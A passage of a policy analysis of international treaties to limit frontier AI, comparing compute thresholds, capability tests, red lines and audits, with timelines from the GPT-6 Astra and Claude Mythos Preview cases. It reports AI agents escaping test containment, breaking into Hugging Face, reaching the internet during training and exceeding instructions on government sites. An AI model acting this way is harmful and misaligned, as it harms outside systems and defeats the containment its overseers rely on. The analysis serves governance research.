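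|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips and building a data centre | No fixed length, since a developer may already own enough chips | At the purchase or during construction | Nowhere, because there is no model |
| Pre-training | For 10^26 FLOP, about 29 days on 100,000 H100s or 290 days on 10,000 | Before the run, or when it reaches the limit | After a test of a checkpoint |
| Post-training | No fixed length, since developers can resume it at any time | At the limit, if the parties count this compute | After a test of a checkpoint |
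| Internal use | 42 days before the public announcement of Claude Mythos Preview | Only if the training broke the limit | Before staff get access, if tests come first |
| Evaluation | 25 days from suspicion to finding for GPT-6 Astra | Only if the training broke the limit | At the suspicion or at the finding |
| Release | Began 2 days after the finding for GPT-6 Astra | Only if the training broke the limit | Before the release |

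The pre-training times assume 40 per cent utilisation. A large data centre usually takes longer to build than one model takes to train in it, so a limit on chips or cluster size can stop a project months before any model exists. A capability criterion cannot apply until partway through pre-training. For some abilities it will apply later, because a model that has only learned to predict text may not yet be able to use the tools that a hacking test requires.

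### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a very capable version of Astra by the end of July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that on 1 August the company announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for at least a decade.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on tests from the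 previous few days and on expert assessments, and published it the day after reaching it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the model did meet the definition. Part of the evidence came from assessments in which experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

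OpenAI took 25 days to go from a suspicion to a finding, but it is unclear from these dates when Astra acquired the ability. If the version tested in early August already had it, the recognition lag was 25 days plus however long the ability had existed before those tests. If training during August added it, the lag was shorter and the first announcement was in effect a correct forecast. Both are possible because OpenAI had paused only some of Astra's training after an incident in July and then continued smaller-scale work.

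On 7 August, before it was certain of the model's capabilities, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring. A treaty could likewise take effect on reasonable suspicion, which would have saved 25 days in this case. Inspectors could then have stopped further training, secured the weights and blocked the release, but OpenAI would already have had a model at or near the reserved level.

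### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic became concerned about Claude Mythos Preview at an earlier stage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access, to check for signs that the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026.

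Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic had used some version of the model internally for six weeks before the public learned of it. Because the company did not say when early signs of the ability appeared in training, outsiders cannot calculate how long it took to develop. They also do not know when in those six weeks Anthropic recognised it.

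The version that staff received in February may also have been much weaker at hacking than the April one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, an early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received on 7 April was about seven months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had concluded from the early checkpoint's results that Anthropic was exaggerating.

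The UK's AI Security Institute also first tested a weaker version. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint took over the institute's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Epoch AI says this newer checkpoint is the version released to partners. If that is right, the partners had the stronger model for about a month while the institute's published results described the weaker one.

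The lag may be longer for the related skill of finding software flaws. Epoch AI distinguishes this from developing an attack on a known flaw, at which Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The model may have been much better at finding flaws, or the rise could reflect more searching, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked software library, after other AI tools had already examined the code. Models may have had a dangerous degree of this skill for some time before anyone spent enough on searching to notice.

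### Harm before release and during training

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main activity began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and said so publicly a day later.

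The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Staff examined another alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. They had the evidence about six weeks before OpenAI's public warning about Astra but misjudged how serious it was, so better measurement alone would not have removed the delay.

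Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking, one level below Critical. The other did most of the work and was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. CyberScoop reports that this model was comparable in scale to Sol and that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents begins when a provider puts a model on the market, so it may not cover the research model, as The Next Web points out. A rule reserving frontier development to an international body would have the same gap if it applied only from release.

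A reservation of Critical models would still have permitted Sol. OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the July tests without its usual safeguards. Sol tried to reach systems outside its task in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. In a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Even so, the comparison suggests that the harm in July depended heavily on how the models behaved and how well OpenAI contained them, neither of which capability tests measure.

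The September incident took place during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline reached the public internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the improvements OpenAI made after July were insufficient. A capability test scheduled for the end of the run would have come too late to prevent the incident.

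OpenAI staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert in September, because an automatic shut-off had not worked, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a stricter standard for its most serious alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Teams were to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was in that class, staff missed the target by two hours.

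Developers may also know about an incident long before anyone else. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed several further incidents on 25 September. During the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, apparently without obtaining non-public information. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Inspectors who relied on a company's own reports would face this delay on top of the time the company took to recognise the problem.

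### Testing at intervals during training

The most direct way to shorten the lag is to test the model while it is still in training. Anthropic ran automated tests related to biological and chemical weapons on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are copies of the model saved during training, and reported the highest score on each test. Repeated testing also helps show when an ability appeared, because if one checkpoint fails a test and a later one passes, the model probably acquired the ability in between, provided the testers worked equally hard on both.

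Even when every test is accurate, there is some delay:

**longest delay = time between checkpoints + time needed to test one**

If inspectors test a checkpoint every 14 days and each test takes 4 days, an ability that appears just after one checkpoint can go unnoticed for 18 days. That is more than half of the 29 days that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take on 100,000 H100s. A larger cluster would finish the run sooner, but each test would still take 4 days.

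Inspectors could schedule tests by compute instead of by date. Anthropic's early safety policy required a new evaluation after each fourfold increase in effective compute. If the training methods stayed the same, a run that ended just before its next scheduled test would have been last tested when it had used only about a quarter of its total compute. Inspectors would need much smaller steps to catch an ability that appears near the end.

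Some evidence takes too long to gather at every checkpoint. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks, about twice as long as the 29-day run. Anthropic's expert reviews and human trials for Mythos Preview took so long that it ran them on an earlier snapshot, then compared automated scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable, in the relevant respects, as the final model. This compromise is reasonable if the automated tests measure the right things. However, two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differed greatly in hacking ability, and benchmarks with scores near the maximum partly hid the difference between the stronger one and its rivals.

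The developer could pause training until the results arrive. At 2024 rental prices, which put a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, pausing 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $2.4 million a day, unless the owner had other work for the chips. OpenAI has shown that a company can bear such delays by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and holding back its largest planned run for longer. But OpenAI chose to pause, and a state that suspected its rivals of continuing would be much less willing to wait.

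Testing also carries risks. The July breach happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, so inspectors who ordered more of these tests would create more opportunities for a breach. They would have to secure the test environment against a model whose abilities they did not yet know. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored.

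### Safety margins

A treaty could also draw its line below the dangerous level, so that work stops while a model is still safe. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" works somewhat like such a margin, because the company took precautions before it was sure they were needed. A treaty would need a more exact rule, such as stopping work at half the score experts consider dangerous.

The margin would have to cover any ability the model could gain between tests and any that testers fail to draw out. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. A margin equal to six months of ordinary progress would probably have been too small for that jump. A margin of 13 months would have been safer, but it would have reserved models more than a year before experts expected them to become dangerous.

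Estimates of ordinary progress also change. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and tracks the task length that models can handle with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted. A threshold set at half the dangerous task length would have given 8 months' warning under the first estimate and less than 5 under the second.

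AISI's measurements also understate what the models can do, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results can be compared over time. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them. Inspectors would therefore need harder tests as well as a wider margin. The IAEA can base its inspection schedule on estimated conversion times for nuclear material, but nobody has a dependable estimate of how quickly an AI model just below a capability threshold could cross it.

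### Forecasts from smaller models

If developers could predict a large model's abilities from smaller models, a capability criterion could apply before the large run began. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale, then started the run on the 28th. It used the smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards, and did not present them as a forecast of whether the larger model would cross a capability threshold.

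Anthropic's early signs correctly suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general, and Anthropic used them to justify its 24-hour review. But Anthropic says it discovered the leap in hacking through later tests. This fits the statistical studies, in which forecasts of average performance were about three times as accurate as forecasts for individual tasks. A general warning is enough to justify closer testing, but a government that wanted to forbid a run because the model might attack power grids would need a warning about that specific capability.

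Tests on small models also cannot show what a developer will decide to teach the large one. OpenAI trained its research model for persistence and teamwork, and an experiment without this training might not have produced the behaviour seen in July. Inspectors could ask the developer to use the same training plan at both scales, but they would have to check again whenever the plan changed.

### What an input criterion would have stopped

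An input criterion avoids the recognition lag, but it does so by restricting activity that may never produce anything dangerous. A company that orders 100,000 chips may intend only to run existing models for its customers. A large training run may fail, or it may produce a model no better than one trained with far less compute. xAI's Grok 4, for example, was no better than GPT-5, which used far less. If the work is stopped at the chip order, no one will learn which of these would have happened.

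Acting early also means relying on an old estimate of what the compute can do. The central estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* study is that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, if a data centre takes a year to build, each operation will achieve as much when it opens as six did when the developer bought the chips. A limit on cluster size that seemed safe at the time of purchase could therefore be six times too high when training begins.

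A compute limit would have treated the two models in the July breach alike, since they were of similar scale. A limit below that scale would have reserved both to the international body, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them, which is an advantage over rules that apply only from release. A limit above that scale would have permitted both and given inspectors no reason to look more closely at the one OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

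Training after pre-training is a greater difficulty for compute thresholds. In August, OpenAI held back reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra because it considered the work too risky. A rule that counted only pre-training compute would not have covered these runs, and even one that counted cumulative training compute could miss a dangerous skill added months later with little compute.

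Some of the added ability needs no training. In the July tests, OpenAI gave its agents reasoning budgets that in some cases far exceeded those in its public products. To cover such gains, a treaty would have to limit inference as well as training, or require new tests whenever the owner of a permitted model let it run for much longer.

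## How treaty proposals choose and combine criteria

Most published plans for limiting frontier AI by treaty use training compute to decide what to forbid, even when they favor judging models by capability. The largest training run permitted differs by a factor of a thousand between plans. Several plans add tests, restrictions on research or rules about how companies use their chips, because a compute limit alone becomes less effective as training methods improve.

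### Where the drafts put the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from four plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from MIRI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. *A Narrow Path* is by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human* is by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

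| Plan | Training banned above | Other bans | Monitoring or licence required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 FLOP | Speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

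Miotti and his co-authors would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute the changes use. The 10^25 FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the others, because they give it as an example from regulatory proposals, in which exceeding it leads to closer scrutiny.

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do. They limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves some margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much, and 50 to 100 existing models had exceeded that limit. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty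 as a precedent because its limits were low enough that the signatories had to scrap ships.

The lower figures in MIRI's draft are based on what a small cluster can do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone with an unmonitored but lawful cluster could exceed the banned level only very slowly.

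The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so inspectors could not stop people from using them, but the limit would restrict how far anyone could improve them. MIRI estimates total compute at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The difference suggests that R1's post-training used about ten times the limit, though this is only a rough estimate because both figures are rounded.

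Al Ramiah and colleagues rejected capability tests as the main criterion because a test designed for known dangers may miss unknown ones. Compute is measurable, and limiting it lets governments act before a dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered including memory speed and the connections between chips, which also affect what a cluster can train, but thought these too complicated for a clear trigger.

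### Banning the work or reserving it

Koopmanschap and Barten class the upper limits in all four plans as prohibitions. Other plans would let an international body develop models that nobody else may. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed that only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve everything above 10^23 FLOP to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, but would forbid even the laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors also propose a joint laboratory and an upper limit that nobody may cross, but they define the laboratory's scope and the limit by levels of risk, "tolerable" and "unacceptable".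 Belfield's joint project would also take over frontier training, but only for the United States and its allies.

The choice between banning the work and reserving it for an international body depends mainly on whether that body could do it safely. MIRI's researchers think nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a system far more capable than people act in human interests. Their draft therefore gives no organisation a general right to exceed the limit, though technical staff under the treaty could approve exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine. They suggest a globally monitored development project as one condition for eventually lifting the ban.

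MIRI's draft partly addresses a worry raised in 1946, that a body with only police functions would miss new dangers. It lets the technical staff examine models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, so they should be able to tell whether methods are improving. But they would learn little about the abilities of much larger models, which only a body with its own frontier programme could study directly.

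### Applying the limits to three models

The following table applies the total-compute limits to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3, as if each plan had been in force when the developers trained them. The compute figures are third-party estimates.

| Model | Training compute | MIRI's draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and co-authors; Aguirre | MAGIC | Bilge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
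| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Reserved | Reserved |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned | Licence needed | Reserved | Reserved |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Banned | Banned | Licence needed | Reserved | Banned for everyone |

DeepSeek-R1 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and is much better at mathematics and programming, although DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute to train it. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would therefore have stopped GPT-4 but allowed DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's draft and MAGIC avoid this only because their limits are low enough to cover both models.

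Neither plan with a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have stopped any of the three on total compute. Miotti's speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s is much stricter. It corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, so at 40 per cent utilisation xAI would have needed more than three and a half years to train Grok 3 on a compliant cluster. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would have allowed the same run in about four and a half months.

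The speed thresholds for licences have a similar effect. Without a licence, a developer could use about 100 H100s under Miotti's plan and would need three years to train DeepSeek-R1. Under Aguirre's plan, the developer could use about 1,000 and finish in four months. These calculations assume that the limits apply to each cluster separately and that nobody combines clusters, as a developer might through decentralised training.

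### Red lines

Capability-based proposals have mostly taken the form of public statements. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. A month later, another statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

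A red line names the danger itself, so governments would not have to lower it each time someone found a cheaper way to train. It would also apply to abilities that a developer adds through post-training, distillation or more inference. The difficulty is deciding what an inspector would check:

| IDAIS red line | What an inspector could check | What governments could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Whether the model can obtain computers and start a working copy in a sealed test network | Whether the test network was realistic |
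| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Records of what the model did in tests and in use | What counts as "unduly" |
| Substantially helping someone design weapons of mass destruction | Expert tests and trials with novices | How much help is substantial, and who may see the results |
| Carrying out cyber-attacks that cause serious harm on its own | Attacks on simulated networks with active defenders | Whether the same attack would work on a real target |
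| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about these abilities | Written reasoning, internal records and results after further training | Whether a clean result means that the model is honest or that it deceived the inspectors |

The second red line is about behaviour, so an inspector would have to watch the model in use as well as test its abilities. Even a real cyber-attack might not settle whether a red line has been crossed. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, governments could still have argued about whether the harm was serious enough.

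Inspectors could not test for superintelligence safely, because they would need a superintelligent model to test. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by combining a capability definition with an input rule. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, then presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build it. The 1946 plan treated an unauthorised uranium mine the same way.

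The burden of proof matters as much as the wording of a red line. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposing views of who should bear it. Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. When a test is inconclusive, as the 2025 laboratory trial largely was, Righetti's approach would leave the model unrestricted, while Miotti and Wasil's would stop it. A reservation based on red lines would need a rule for these cases, which may be common.

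Finke (2026) thinks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that capability limits could in principle be permanent if they described the danger accurately. But nobody has written definitions that would withstand determined attempts to evade them, and governments may want to keep some of the restricted abilities for their economic value. Finke therefore favours a compute limit with rules for relaxing it.

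### Compute as the trigger, audits as the decision

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that uses compute to decide which models to oversee and audits to decide whether to pause their development. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold comes under international oversight but may continue to work on it. Auditors examine the model, the company's security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes can pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

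Auditing the capabilities of models above a compute threshold would avoid some of the errors that come from using a compute limit alone. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, auditors would examine both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 and could pause the first while allowing the second. Governments could also set a low threshold, because the developer of a harmless model would lose only the time and money spent on the audit. The EU's law similarly combines a compute figure with a capability definition, but uses them to assign regulatory duties.

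The decision to pause would still depend on tests, which have the weaknesses already described, and auditors would have to finish them before the model did any harm. The treaty would also need a rule for when the American and Chinese institutes disagree. If one institute could impose a pause alone, it could hold back a rival's companies, but if both had to agree, either government could block a pause to protect its own companies.

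MIRI's draft combines compute and capability criteria for smaller training runs. Before starting a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical staff can then ask for checkpoints and pause the run if they see worrying abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft relies on compute alone and does not require testing the model.

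According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold that combines a model's compute, its number of parameters and whether developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI concedes that capability is hard to predict and that this criterion may be hard to enforce.

### Compute limits joined to research restrictions

MIRI's draft would restrict AI research as well as training, because a compute limit leaves developers free to find better methods. The researchers assume that training becomes 3x more efficient each year, and they are also concerned about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach that did not rely on today's kind of training might need so much less compute that the treaty's limits would give little protection.

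The draft would prohibit research that could advance general-purpose AI or undermine the inspections. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could then look for unfamiliar code in permitted runs, which could be evidence of prohibited research elsewhere.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce such a ban. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code for new training methods without revealing the rest to foreign inspectors. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as a US securities programme does. That programme gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. Testers could also look for models that perform better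 than the approved methods should allow. The capability test would then be evidence of a research violation, and inspectors would not need to decide whether the model was dangerous.

The main weakness is that small experiments are hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. No known technique could reliably find clusters of that size. But researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea works at scale, and many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in larger ones. An illegal project could therefore make discoveries unnoticed but would probably become easier to detect as it tried to use them.

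Scher expects a ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from 3x to about 1.1x. Training within a fixed compute limit would then take about 21 years to become ten times more efficient, compared with two years otherwise. Progress may well slow less than this, especially once AI systems do much of the research, because such systems are easy to copy and small ones run on consumer hardware.

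Research restrictions also bring back the disputes about purpose that the 1946 plan tried to avoid, because an inspector has to understand an experiment to decide whether it advances general-purpose AI. That plan also reserved research on atomic explosives, but the field was narrower than research on training AI models, and companies did not need it for ordinary products.

### Limits on how companies use their chips

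In 2026, the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for slowing AI development. It wrote them for American regulation but thinks similar rules could work in an international agreement. None of them sets a maximum size for a training run.

| Option | What a company must do | The AI Futures Project's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all its compute to serve customers | Simple to enforce, but only a stopgap |
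| Compute shares | Use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Measurable and hard to apply unfairly, but gains most time at low capability levels, when delay is worth less |
| Older models only | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Slows progress more than shares do at high capability levels, and less at low ones |
| Risk cap | Keep its assessed risk below a limit, such as 1% a month | Best if done well, but vulnerable to poor or biased assessors |

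The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, then use either shares or the rule on older models as it moved towards the risk cap.

The compute shares combine an input rule with a capability measure. A company could use 5 per cent of its compute to make models more capable, and the rest would go to serving customers and safety research. Auditors would track the models' capabilities, for example on Epoch AI's index, and the government would adjust the shares in response. Companies would have to publish the research done with the safety share because auditors would struggle to distinguish safety research from other research. A company that used this share to improve its models would therefore have to give the results to its competitors.

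A limit set as a share of a company's compute restricts how fast the company can advance relative to its size, but it does not prevent large training runs. If a company owned the equivalent of a million H100s, 5 per cent would be 50,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A treaty that reserved dangerous models to an international body would therefore need a separate limit on total compute or capability.

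The rule on older models addresses the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. It would also delay when a model could sabotage that work or pass its own goals to the next model. Auditors could check a model's age from company records, but they would also have to decide which of its tasks counted as AI research.

Under the risk cap, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an irreversible catastrophe. The limit would apply to a weighted average of their estimates. The AI Futures Project prefers this cap because it rewards safer methods as well as slower progress. It would give a company reason to withdraw a model caught trying to influence its successor's goals, which a compute rule would not. But the suggested limit of 1 per cent a month is very high. If three companies each ran that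 risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but argues that developing AI at full speed would be even more dangerous.

It also concedes that risk assessments are more open to political abuse than the other options. A government could use them to punish a company it disliked, and bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. This may be the decisive objection between rival states. If American assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5 per cent and Chinese assessors put it at 3 per cent, an equally weighted average would be 1.75 per cent and the company would have to stop. If the American estimate counted for four-fifths, the average would be exactly 1 per cent. The two governments would have to negotiate the weights before they could use the method.

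One objection to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is that it proposes risk assessments but doesn't specify who decides when the United States and China interpret the same evidence differently. The AI Futures Project recognises part of this problem, since it expects the two governments to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than one government would. Plan A does include a provision in case the agreement fails and chips it had kept away from AI research suddenly become available for it. This provision is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to both sides' chips.

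*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes how auditors could check what share of a company's compute goes to improving AI capabilities. The company would record each job run on its chips, including the user, the model and the hours of chip time. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs by whether they could make models more capable. Every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from those it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report. In one example, the share of compute that improves capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

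Dean and Larsen accept that the basic method could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The system has only been proposed, and a trial in a working company would be better evidence. How much the error matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a limit of 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent. Under the AI Futures Project's limit of 5 per cent, it could be using 11 per cent, more than twice the limit.

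The loopholes that most concern Dean and Larsen include compute missing from the company's records and mislabeled research. They admit that work that improves capabilities is hard to define. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. This would save inspectors time but miss the small experiments that Scher describes.

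Other recent proposals also measure progress instead of setting a fixed limit. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research, with incentives for companies that exceed them to shift resources to other work, such as new applications. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures for how the *perplexity* of its models had improved in pre-training, and proposed that companies use this measure to pace development. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Under the scaling law described earlier, a tenfold increase in compute from the level of Llama 3.1 405B would lower it only from about 6.2 to 5.9. Auditors could measure it quickly during training if all companies used the same text, but it would leave out everything a model gains from post-training.

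### Research spending as a trigger

A treaty could also apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research in a year. This would cover post-training, distillation and models that a company never releases, including the research model in the July breach. Nobody would have to assign compute to each model, and inspectors would know in advance which companies to visit.

Spending on AI development is harder to measure than it appears. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities in how cost and compute are counted create loopholes. For example, the widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covered the final training run but not the research and experiments before it. Casper and colleagues also want accounting rules that do not discourage companies from reducing risks. If spending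 on safety tests counted towards a threshold, a company just below it would have a reason to run fewer tests.

Spending is hard to compare between countries because the same sum pays for different numbers of researchers and chips, and a state can give its companies free electricity or computing time. Government laboratories may not publish accounts. Spending is also a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, so it would work better for choosing which organisations to inspect than for deciding which models to reserve.

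### Who may move the limit

MIRI's draft has the most detailed rules for changing its thresholds. A technical body proposes changes, overseen by an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either country can veto a change. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

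This allows a quick response, but it favours the existing limit. If the technical body lowered the ban from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP after a breakthrough and one country objected, the limit would return to 10^24 a month later. Developers could then use the new method at the old scale. The veto also makes it hard to raise the limit, but developers gain from better methods even if nobody raises it. A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop, so a disagreement would leave the stricter rule in place.

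Other proposals rely more on regular review. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel that can act quickly, and suggest using capability tests to set the new compute limit. The panel would lower the limit when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. For example, if developers had needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a given average test score and one then reached it with 2.5 × 10^24, the panel could cut the limit by a factor of four. The tests would cover general ability, so the panel would not need to identify every danger. However, developers would have a reason to hide efficient new methods, because revealing them would lower the limit for everyone.

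A limit that governments can only tighten may also be hard to sustain, because states would give up benefits even after researchers had solved the safety problems. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and end. Most just allow members to withdraw. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and serious social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw after four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

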